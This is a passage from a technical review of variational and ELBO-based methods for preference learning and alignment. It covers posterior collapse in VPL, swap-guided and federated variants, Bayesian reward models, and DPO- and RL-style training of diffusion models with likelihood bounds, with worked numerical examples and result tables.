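| 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.2% | 0% | 62.5% | 86% |

A single reward model scored 62.6% with two types and 57.4% with four. VPL therefore gained nothing from z in any row, including the two where most coordinates were active.

These results came from different data than the 2024 ones, so the two don't necessarily conflict. When two equally common types of user judge the same pairs, a single reward can reach 62.6% accuracy only if the types agree on at least a quarter of the pairs. The reward network could therefore improve without using z, and some past choices revealed nothing about the user's type.

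### Three diagnostics

The swap test exchanges the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's pairs, creating a fictitious user with the opposite preferences. If the encoder has learned anything about preferences, its output should change. In a successful run on Pets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run with the 8-billion-parameter model, neither changed. However, Kim and Kim also report that VPL reached 75% accuracy with the larger model on Pets, against 61% for a single reward. A model that does not use z could not achieve this, so the collapsed run may not be typical of those behind the accuracy figures.

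The active-units count is the number of coordinates of z whose mean has a variance above 0.005 across users. This count depends on the scale of z. If the encoder made every mean and standard deviation 100 times smaller and the reward network multiplied z by 100, the predictions would stay the same but the variances would fall by a factor of 10,000. At a KL weight of 3 × 10⁻⁷, this change would worsen the objective by at most about 0.0014. A count of zero at a very small KL weight is therefore weak evidence of collapse unless accuracy also matches that of a single reward.

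The swap test and the active-units count examine only the encoder. To test whether the reward network uses z, Kim and Kim compare the log-probability of a user's choice under the encoder's z with its log-probability under a z drawn from the prior. In the earlier example, annotators pick the accurate response with probability 0.9 or 0.3, depending on their type. If the encoder correctly identifies an accuracy-minded user, the log-probability of an accurate choice is −0.11. Under random draws from the two types, the average is −0.65, so the difference is 0.55. In a collapsed model, both log-probabilities are log 0.6, so the difference is zero. Kim and Kim found a negligible difference for VPL and a lasting one for SPL.

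This comparison can also be misleading when the KL weight is tiny. The encoder's outputs may then lie far from the prior, so a draw from the prior can be unlike any input the reward network was trained on. Predictions would get worse even if z carried no useful information about the user. Using another user's z instead of a draw from the prior avoids this problem.

### Why lowering the KL weight did not help

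The usual explanation for collapse is that the KL penalty outweighs the benefit of using z. Encoding which of four equally common types a user belongs to requires an average KL of at least log 4 = 1.39. At a weight of 0.125, z must raise the average log-probability of a choice by 0.17 to offset the penalty. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of 0.000004 is enough. The penalty was thus already negligible in Kim and Kim's experiments, and reducing it further could hardly strengthen the incentive to use z. With two types, VPL had no active coordinates at the smallest weight, where the usual explanation predicts that collapse is least likely.

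The two causes that Kim and Kim suggest, noisy feedback and a reward network that can predict choices without z, can together stop the encoder from learning. At first, z is mostly noise, and the reward network can lower its loss by relying less on z. But the encoder learns to predict choices only through the effect of z on the rewards. Once that effect disappears, the encoder is trained mainly by the KL term, which pulls q towards the prior.

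Even with a small KL weight, the encoder may drift to the prior quickly, because AdamW, the optimiser Kim and Kim used, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. Their training curves fit this account, since the encoder's means and variances contained some information early in training and then drifted to the prior's values. Lowering the KL weight cannot give the encoder a useful training signal, so a remedy has to make z informative early or make the reward network depend on z.

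### Swap-guided Preference Learning

SPL changes VPL in three ways. The first is an extra loss based on the swap test. With μ′ and ℓ′ for the mean and log-variance after the swap, and η for an adjustable weight, it is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + ½η(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

This loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction. Cosines do not depend on vector length, so the loss can be zero even when the means are very small.

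The second change replaces the Gaussian q with an inverse autoregressive flow. A flow starts from a Gaussian sample and applies a series of invertible steps, each of which shifts and rescales the coordinates. The result can have several peaks, and its log-density is still easy to compute:

log q(final z) = log q(initial z) − sum of the logarithms of the scales

In SPL, the encoder also produces a context vector for the real choices and another for the swapped ones. Half their difference controls the shifts, and half their sum controls the scales. The difference changes sign when a user's choices are swapped, so the shifts depend on which responses the user chose.

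The third change is in the reward network, where VPL appends z to the response's embedding and SPL instead uses z to scale and shift every coordinate of the embedding.

Kim and Kim tested combinations of these changes on the four-type data with the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Changes used | Accuracy | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Swap loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Flow and swap loss | 62.1% | 94% |
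| Flow and new conditioning | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

There was no gain without the flow, and Kim and Kim attribute its benefit to a richer posterior. The split context vector also helps, since accuracy was only 60.6% with a standard flow and the other two changes. The swap loss added almost nothing once the other two changes were in place, but with the 3-billion-parameter model, removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

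SPL needs more than a few choices per user. With only two to four, the smaller model scored 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for a single reward. The 62% in the main results may also be well below what is possible, since a reward model trained and tested on a single type reached 77% in Poddar and colleagues' version of the four-type data.

### VPL when data stay on users' devices

Federated learning keeps each user's data on their own device, called a client, and sends only model updates to a central server. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* adapts VPL to this setting. In its main experiments, half the clients have only helpfulness comparisons and the other half have only harmlessness comparisons. Under plain federated VPL, the two groups overlap in plots of z, which the paper interprets as posterior collapse caused by scarce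 local data.

The proposed remedy replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' posteriors, and each client learns its own weights. A second loss pulls z towards one of two prototype vectors, which the server assigns by clustering the clients. The number of prototypes matches the number of groups in the data, so the experiments do not show whether the method could infer the number of groups.

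The table gives win rates against a frozen baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, in a test with ten training clients and ten new ones.

| Method | Helpfulness, training clients | Helpfulness, new clients | Harmlessness, training clients | Harmlessness, new clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | 46.4% | 47.3% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| Plain federated VPL | 56.2% | 49.3% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| Mixture prior and prototypes | 65.3% | 63.2% | 94.3% | 91.2% |

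Plain federated VPL lost most of its advantage on new clients, while the full method kept nearly all of it. But the published formula does not explain the gain. It adds an adjustment that depends only on z to the scores of the options "first response" and "second response". For a user with a fixed z, this adjustment is the same for every pair regardless of content, so it can represent a habit of choosing the first option but not a preference for helpful answers. In the published training algorithm, however, z comes from the same labelled pair whose label the model then predicts, so z may carry information about the label.

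### Other hidden variables

Variational methods can also infer hidden quantities other than an annotator's tastes. ICRM infers the preference probability itself (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*). VRM infers weights on several objectives (Liu and colleagues). AVA infers the reward (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*).

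| Method | Hidden variable | Approximating family | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM | probability that one response beats the other | Beta | uniform |
| VRM | objective weights; features of each response | Dirichlet; Gaussian | fixed Dirichlet; standard Gaussian |
| AVA | reward after each token | Gaussian | standard Gaussian |

Each method outputs a distribution, which represents its uncertainty. This uncertainty is calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Checking calibration requires simulated users with known hidden values, or repeated judgements of the same pair. The main experiments on these three methods, and on VPL and SPL, do not include this check.

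### A preference probability inferred from examples

ICRM reads N example comparisons in its prompt and then judges a new pair. Its hidden variable z is the probability that the chosen response wins, and its approximate posterior is a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. The network outputs two scores for each response. The difference between the first scores determines the mean p through the logistic function, as in Bradley–Terry. The second scores determine a concentration τ, and a larger τ makes the distribution narrower. The objective is

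E_q[log z] − (λ/N) KL(q, uniform),  with q = Beta(τp, τ(1 − p))

where λ is an adjustable constant. At λ/N = 1, this is the exact ELBO for one observed win under a uniform prior. The optimum is then Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3, as Bayes' rule requires. Hong and colleagues prove that the optimum for a single comparison is always finite, so p never reaches 1. They present this as protection against over-optimisation. The protection weakens as N grows. With λ = 0.1, the optimal mean is 0.92 for one example and 0.998 for 64.

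The same algebra shows what the concentration means. If the response wins a share w of such comparisons, the optimum is

Beta(1 + wN/λ, 1 + (1 − w)N/λ)

Its concentration is 2 + N/λ, whatever the value of w, so the stated uncertainty depends only on the number of examples and the developer's choice of λ. A network that minimises the loss exactly will therefore be equally confident after 64 relevant examples and after 64 irrelevant ones.

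Hong and colleagues report a calibration error for the model's decisions, not its probabilities. They flipped the labels of a fraction f of the examples and recorded how often the model's decisions followed the flipped preference. The error is the average gap between that rate and f, and it fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64. A perfectly calibrated model could do worse than ICRM on this measure. If the flipped preference really held with probability f for every pair, such a model would give it probability f each time, so its decisions would never follow the flipped preference when f is below one half and would always follow it when f is above. Its error over the eleven fractions tested would be 0.18.

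Steering with examples works well. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, compared with 70.2% for a fixed Bradley–Terry model. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, ICRM followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy. The KL term contributed to the proportional response, reducing the average gap from 0.25 to 0.10 with 32 examples on safety data.

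Hong and colleagues also used ICRM as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 37.2% to 53.8% with λ = 0.1, but only to 50.2% with λ = 0.5. Training with an exact answer checker gave 50.4%.

### Weights on several objectives

A Dirichlet distribution suits VRM's hidden weights because its samples are positive numbers that add to one. The weights depend on the prompt, not the annotator, so VRM does not personalise rewards. Its bound has separate KL terms for the weights and the features.

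An additional loss trains the weights to match targets based on UltraFeedback's scores for attributes such as honesty and helpfulness. Liu and colleagues standardise the chosen response's scores and convert them into target weights with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. But a high score doesn't show that an attribute decided the choice. If both responses score 1 for honesty, but the chosen one scores 0 for helpfulness and the rejected one scores −2, honesty's target weight is 73%, even though the responses differ only in helpfulness.

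On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, VRM raised accuracy from 88.98% to 92.36%. Liu and colleagues also used VRM to train Qwen3-8B, which then had a win rate of 84.0% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 60.4% with an ordinary reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was lower with VRM, 52.0% against 55.3%. Removing the additional loss barely changed reward accuracy, so the loss mainly helps by giving the weights names that people can interpret.

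Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on the error rate for new comparisons and argue that it becomes tight with enough data. The bound adds a penalty to the training error:

√[(total KL + smaller terms) / (2n − 1)]

where n is the number of training comparisons. The total KL is a sum over all of them, so it grows with n. If the average KL per comparison is 2, the penalty stays near 1 however large the dataset is, and the bound says nothing. For large n, the penalty approaches zero only if the average KL does too, which is what happens in posterior collapse.

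### The reward as a hidden variable

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, on the assumption that the demonstrator tends to choose actions that lead to high reward. The Bayesian version infers a distribution over rewards. For demonstrations D and reward function R, the bound is

E_q[log p(D | R)] − KL(q(R), p(R))

The first term is hard to compute, because the probability of a demonstration depends on the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward. AVA avoids this with a second network output Q, which estimates the total future reward of each next token. At each token, it maximises

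log π_Q(next token) − KL(q(R), N(0, 1)) + ω log q(δ)

Here π_Q is the policy that prefers tokens with high Q, and N(0, 1) is the standard Gaussian. δ, the current value of Q minus the discounted value at the next step, should equal the reward just received. The last term, with adjustable weight ω, keeps the rewards and the policy consistent but is not part of the ELBO.

This term also affects the stated uncertainty. If δ always equals the mean of q, the terms that depend on the standard deviation s are (1 − ω) log s − s²/2. Their sum is largest at s² = 1 − ω when ω is below 1, and s shrinks towards zero when ω is 1 or more. In this ideal case, the variance depends only on the developer's choice of ω, not on the data.

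For preference pairs, Cai and colleagues derive a lower bound that contains log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected text. Their implementation replaces this term with −log p. When p is 10⁻⁶⁰, log(1 − p) is almost zero and gives no useful gradient, while −log p still pushes p down strongly. But −log p has no upper limit, so the implemented objective is no longer a lower bound.

AVA was more accurate than Bradley–Terry in all six combinations of small reward model and dataset, which covered helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries. The gains ranged from 0.25 percentage points (70.02% to 70.27%, for harmlessness with GPT-2) to 7.3 points (67.6% to 74.8%, for helpfulness with BART). A version trained on only the chosen responses also did well, with the best result in two of the six. As a direct replacement for DPO, AVA made little difference. It won 13.7% of comparisons and lost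 12.5% on harmlessness, and won 44.9% and lost 44.1% on summaries.

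## Training when the policy's likelihood can only be bounded

A next-token model can compute the exact response probabilities that DPO needs. Diffusion models, the leading approach to image generation and a newer one for text, need a lot of computation to do this, so developers use an ELBO instead. The hidden variable in this ELBO is the sequence of intermediate states through which the model reached the response.

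### Many routes to one output

A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). For text, this process usually replaces more and more tokens with a mask symbol until all are masked, and the model learns to fill them in.

Suppose the only tokens are *a* and *b*, and the model fills two positions one at a time in random order. If it fills the first position first, it chooses *a* there with probability 0.5 and then *a* in the second with probability 0.8, so it writes *aa* with probability 0.4. If it fills the second position first, the probabilities are 0.2 and then 0.5, which gives 0.1. The two orders are equally likely, so the likelihood of *aa* is the average, 0.25. For a response of 200 tokens, the average is over about 10³⁷⁵ orders.

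The ELBO averages the logarithms of the route probabilities, which gives −1.61 here, while the true log-likelihood is log 0.25 = −1.39. The gap of 0.22 is the KL divergence between the approximating distribution q, which gives each order probability 1/2, and the posterior given *aa*, which gives the orders probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The gap would be zero if every order gave the same route probability, as happens when all the model's predictions come from a single distribution over texts.

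For a response of L tokens, this bound has a form that is easy to sample. Pick a number l from 1 to L at random, mask l random tokens, and ask the model to predict them:

ELBO(y) = average of (L/l) Σ_masked log p(token | visible tokens)

Each sample takes one pass through the network. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) prefer masking a fixed number of tokens to masking each token independently, because fixing the number makes the estimate less noisy.

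For images, the process adds Gaussian noise in T steps. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) notes that computing the probability of an image requires integrating over the whole sampling path. The ELBO replaces this integral with a KL divergence between two Gaussians at each step. When their variances are equal, this KL is proportional to the squared distance between their means. The bound therefore reduces to a weighted average of squared errors ‖ε − ε_π(y_t, t)‖², where y_t is the image after t steps of noise, ε is the noise added and ε_π is the network's prediction of it.

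### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues extended DPO to image models under the name Diffusion-DPO. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, and *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) both restate the derivation, which has three steps:

1. Penalise the KL divergence between whole sampling paths instead of final images. The path KL is never smaller, so it is an upper bound on the original penalty. A path's probability is a product of known Gaussian steps, so the DPO derivation works with paths in place of responses.
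2. Average the log-ratio over paths that lead to the image, because the dataset contains only the image. Sampling such paths from the model is expensive, so use paths made by adding noise to the image.
3. Move the average over time steps outside the function −log σ. Since this function is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the result an upper bound on the loss, and each update needs only one noise level per image.

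After step 2, the average log-ratio for an image is exactly ELBO_π − ELBO_ref, because both bounds contain the same probability of the noising path and it cancels. Writing e for a squared error, the margin at one noise level is

−βTω [(e_π(y_w) − e_ref(y_w)) − (e_π(y_l) − e_ref(y_l))]

where ω is the weight of that noise level. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) approximates the weights that come out of the derivation as 1, so the usual loss uses a reweighted version of the bounds.

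Diffusion-DPO permits the same displacement as DPO. Suppose βTω = 100 and the reference has a denoising error of 0.10 on both images. If training lowers the error on the chosen image to 0.08 and raises it on the rejected one to 0.11, the margin is 3 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049. Errors of 0.12 and 0.15 give the same margin, even though the policy has become worse at denoising the chosen image.

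The last line of the derivation in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* has a plus where a minus belongs, before the reference's error on the rejected image. With the plus, training in this example would start at a margin of 20, where the gradient weight σ(−20) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the policy would barely learn.

Li and colleagues show that, in a version with many samples from the reference policy, Diffusion-DPO minimises a forward KL to the target distribution over paths. They propose minimising the reverse KL instead, and report that this gives the best scores on PickScore, a learned measure of human preference, for every base model and test set. They also assume that the label is wrong with a small probability α, so their loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − α)/α), or 4.6 at α = 0.01. A forward KL with the same α would be lowest at the same margin,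 so a comparison with ordinary Diffusion-DPO changes both the direction of the KL and the assumed label noise.

### Four bounds in place of four likelihoods

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, applied the same idea to LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. They replace each log-likelihood in the DPO margin with its ELBO:

margin = β[ELBO_π(y_w) − ELBO_ref(y_w)] − β[ELBO_π(y_l) − ELBO_ref(y_l)]

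Each log-likelihood in the margin is replaced by a lower bound, but two of them are subtracted, so the estimated margin is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true margin. Suppose the reference model has the same log-likelihood and the same bound for both responses, and the policy's true log-likelihoods are −50 for the chosen response and −52 for the rejected one. The true margin is 2β. If the policy's bounds are −53 for both, the estimated margin is zero, even though the policy gives the chosen response a higher likelihood.

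The gaps between bound and log-likelihood cancel if each model has the same gap on both responses, or if the policy has the same gap as the reference on each response. The second condition holds at the start of training, however large the gaps are, because the policy is then a copy of the reference, but it may not hold afterwards. A developer can check the gaps exactly for short answers, because a five-token answer has only 31 masked versions, and the model's predictions for these determine the likelihood under all 120 token orders.

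Zhu and colleagues argue that the gaps are negligible in a well-trained model and that the symmetry of the DPO loss reduces what remains. Their theorems concern a different error, which comes from estimating the four ELBOs with a few random masks.

### Why noise biases the loss

Suppose the margin computed from the exact bounds is 0, so the loss should be 0.693. If the estimated margin is +2 or −2 with equal chance, the loss is 0.127 or 2.127, and the average is 1.127. The average loss is too high even though the margin estimates are correct on average, because −log σ is convex (Jensen's inequality). Diffusion-DPO uses the same inequality in its third step, accepting a higher loss in exchange for updates that take little compute.

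Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most the standard deviation of the estimated margin, averaged over pairs, and that the variance this noise adds to one pair's loss is at most four times the margin's variance. In the example, the bias is 0.434 and the limit is 2. Reducing the margin's variance therefore limits both errors, and they do this in three ways:

- **More samples.** They use n = 8 masked versions of each response. The variance falls in proportion to 1/n.
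- **One masked version per noise level.** The variance of an estimate has the form U/(number of levels) + V/n, where U is the variation between noise levels and V the variation between maskings at the same level. With n fixed, it is lowest when every sample has its own level.
- **Shared masks.** The policy and the reference see the same masked versions. If each estimate has variance 100 and their correlation is 0.99, the variance of the difference is 2 instead of 200.

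They call the third step antithetic sampling, but Jindal and colleagues call the same technique common random numbers. The next table shows how each choice affects variance and scores on GSM8K, HumanEval (a programming test) and Arena-Hard (a set of open-ended requests).

| Levels × maskings | Shared masks | Margin variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
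| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Without shared masks, the margin's variance is about a thousand times higher, yet GSM8K accuracy falls by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score rises. The damage is limited because noise in the reference's bounds affects the gradient only through the weight σ(−margin), which always lies between 0 and 1. GSM8K accuracy correlates more closely with gradient variance than with margin variance.

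Training the original model for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs with n = 8 produced LLaDA 1.5. Scores rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, from 49.4 to 52.4 on HumanEval, from 62.2 to 66.2 on the instruction-following test IFEval and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard, but only from 42.2 to 42.6 on MATH. Sampling increased training compute about eightfold, but the total was still under 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

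Some of the improvement probably comes from the data, which Zhu and colleagues filtered with a reward model and partly replaced with responses from stronger models. They did not compare LLaDA 1.5 with a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone. Even with a single sample, GSM8K accuracy was 1.5 points above the original model's. In *DARE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method in a codebase shared with other methods, where it raised GSM8K accuracy from 76.5 to 81.9 and MATH accuracy from 34.6 to 35.8.

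### Why lowering a lower bound can fail

In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient raises A log π(y), where the advantage A is a response's reward minus the average reward of its group. Replacing log π(y) with the ELBO, a lower bound, is safe when A is positive, because raising the bound raises the minimum possible likelihood. When A is negative, training lowers the bound, which doesn't guarantee that the likelihood falls.

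In the two-token example, the routes to *aa* had probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. If training changes them to 0.6 and 0.001, the ELBO falls from −1.61 to −3.71, even though the likelihood of *aa* rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

The sandwiched policy gradient (SPG), which Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) introduce in *SPG*, raises the ELBO of good responses and lowers an upper bound for bad ones. The upper bound comes from an inequality that holds for any power k ≥ 1:

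log π(y) ≤ (1/k) log E_q[(p(y, path) / q(path | y))^k]

At k = 1 the two sides are equal, but the expectation requires too much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore split it into one term per token. This adds a constant, which they drop because it does not depend on the policy and so does not affect the gradient.

The constant does affect what the bound guarantees. For two tokens, 100 evenly spaced masking steps and k = 1, it is 4 log 100 ≈ 18.4, whereas no log-probability can exceed zero. Without the constant, the formula is not always an upper bound. If the two routes to *aa* give it probabilities of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, the true log-likelihood is −0.89 but the formula gives −1.39. The constant is zero when k is at least the number of tokens, but the experiments used k between 1 and 2 for responses of 256 tokens, so the guarantee is too weak to explain the results.

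A better explanation is the shape of the gradient, which their toy example shows. Let u be the probability of the correct first token when the second is visible, and v its probability when both are masked. The first token contributes

lower bound: ½(log u + log v)

upper bound: (1/k) log[(uᵏ + vᵏ)/2]

With u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, the lower bound is eight times as sensitive to v as to u, so minimising it mainly reduces the probability that is already small. Reducing v to 0.001 lowers the bound from −1.26 to −3.57, while the average of u and v falls only from 0.45 to 0.40. At k = 2, the upper bound is eight times as sensitive to u as to v, so minimising it reduces the larger probability first.

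The upper bound is harder to estimate, because the logarithm of a sampled average is biased. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried an equal mixture of the two bounds. They prove that the best mixture has a less noisy gradient than either bound alone, but they did not compute the best proportions. The table shows the accuracy of LLaDA-8B-Instruct after training with each treatment of bad responses, averaged over three response lengths. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number using arithmetic.

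| Bad responses | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower bound | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

On every task, using the bad responses at all mattered more than the choice of bound. Matching the masks to how the model generates text could matter as much. LLaDA fills a response block by block, so SPG masks part of one block, leaves earlier blocks almost entirely visible and hides later ones. Compared with random masks, this raised Countdown accuracy from 45.4 to 69.3 with the upper bound and from 62.8 to 69.9 with the mixture. The main results come from the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

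A simpler method adds a constant to all the rewards so that none is negative, which makes the ELBO valid for every response. Two versions of this method scored only 25.4 and 31.6 on Countdown, compared with 69.9 for the mixture. Wang and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of bad responses keeps the policy exploring, and that shifting the rewards removes this benefit.

SPG does not improve every model. When Yang and colleagues trained Dream-7B, another diffusion language model, SPG lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 77.2 to 59.4 and its MATH accuracy from 39.6 to 25.2. BGPO, which also relies on likelihood bounds, raised them to 83.9 and 48.9.

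### Unpaired feedback

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses that users marked as good or bad. Jindal and colleagues adapt it to diffusion models as ELBO-KTO. Each response has a score d = ELBO_π(y) − ELBO_ref(y), and its loss is

λ[1 − σ(±β(d − b))]

with plus for good responses and minus for bad ones. λ is a class weight and b is a baseline. The loss stays between 0 and λ, so pushing down one bad response brings only a limited gain, whereas the log-probability terms in Abdolmaleki and colleagues' objective have no such limit.

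Ordinary KTO uses the policy's KL from the reference as the baseline. That takes too much compute here, so ELBO-KTO uses the average score in the training batch instead. Subtracting this average also removes any change in the gap between the likelihood and its bound that all the responses share, which helps because there is no paired rejected response to cancel it. But the loss stays the same if every score in the batch falls equally, so good responses can still become less likely.

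The baseline raised win rates against the original LLaDA-8B-Instruct by 5 to 9 percentage points in three settings. On a dataset of about 13,500 labelled responses, the best run had a win rate of 65.9%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 70.1% for the dataset's own good responses. On UltraFeedback, ELBO-KTO reached 62.3% and the chosen responses 61.6%. LLaDA 1.5 scored 57.2% and 60.3% on the two datasets, but was trained on different data. Jindal and colleagues also prove bounds on bias and variance. As in LLaDA 1.5, these bounds cover sampling error, not the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood.

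### Training collapse and the mismatch with generation

Reinforcement learning often reuses samples from a slightly older policy and weights each one by π(y)/π_old(y) to correct for the difference between the policies. With diffusion models, developers estimate this ratio by exponentiating the difference between two ELBOs, so an error of 3 in that difference changes the weight by a factor of about 20.

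*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second error that would remain even if the gap were zero. The ELBO describes a model that fills positions in random order, but real systems usually start with the positions they are most confident about, working block by block and filling several tokens at a time. In the two-token example, the model gives *b* a probability of 0.8 in the second position, so a confident-first sampler fills that position first. It therefore writes *aa* with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, not 0.25.

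They argue that these two errors degrade performance and can cause training to collapse, citing other work for the collapse. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) directly compares four variants. Splitting the ELBO into a separate ratio for each token led to instability and eventual collapse. This split is unjustified because only the sum over tokens bounds the log-likelihood. Using one ratio for the whole response was stable and reached the highest reward of the four, so ELBOs do not always cause collapse. That method, ESPO, also divides the log-ratio by the response length, so a log-ratio of 20 for 200 tokens gives a weight of 1.1 instead of about 500 million. This makes the weight incorrect, but training remains stable.

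Tang and colleagues avoid the ratio altogether. Their method, guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD), starts from the target distribution for one training round, which is the old policy reweighted by exp(ψA(y)), where ψ sets the strength of the update. If all the models use the same masking process, the target's predictions for a partly masked response y_t satisfy

log p*(y | y_t) = log p_old(y | y_t) + ψA(y) − log Z(y_t)

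GDSD trains the network to match the right-hand side by squared error, with a second squared term that keeps it close to the reference. The network outputs all these log-probabilities directly, so GDSD needs no ELBO, and a negative advantage just lowers the target.

The normalising constant Z(y_t) is again intractable, and the simplest version of GDSD ignores it. This is inaccurate when the visible tokens already determine the outcome. If every completion of y_t has an advantage of 1, the target equals the old policy, but the simplified loss trains the policy to make every completion more likely. A second version subtracts each position's average log-probability over the vocabulary, which removes the constant.

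Both versions are also limited because the network predicts masked tokens independently. Suppose the old policy gives *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* equal probability, and ψA is 1 when the tokens match and −1 otherwise. With both tokens masked, the target probabilities of *aa* and *bb* are 44% each, which no pair of independent predictions can reproduce. The network can learn the pattern only from examples with one token visible.

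The table gives average accuracies for the earlier methods and both versions of GDSD.

| Method | Sudoku, Dream | Countdown, Dream | Sudoku, LLaDA | Countdown, LLaDA | GSM8K, LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | – | – | 82.4 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| ESPO | 71.8 | 66.8 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| GDSD, constant ignored | 81.3 | 67.5 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| GDSD, centred | 91.4 | 83.5 | 91.0 | 80.4 | 84.0 |

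Centring helped greatly on Dream but lowered two of the three LLaDA scores. Tang and colleagues suggest that centring can overfit because it fits the training reward more closely. Some baseline figures come from earlier papers. The results show that reinforcement learning can work well without an ELBO, but they don't isolate how much harm the ELBO did, because GDSD also changes the loss function.

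Another remedy is to record the steps the model took during generation and compute their probability. This removes the mismatch but requires gradients through every step. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one such method took 7.5 minutes per update, compared with 0.6 minutes for SPG, and reached only 46.1 on Countdown. CJ-GRPO, another method that trains on the generation steps, had the best GSM8K scores in Yang and colleagues' comparison, with 85.6 on LLaDA and 85.7 on Dream.
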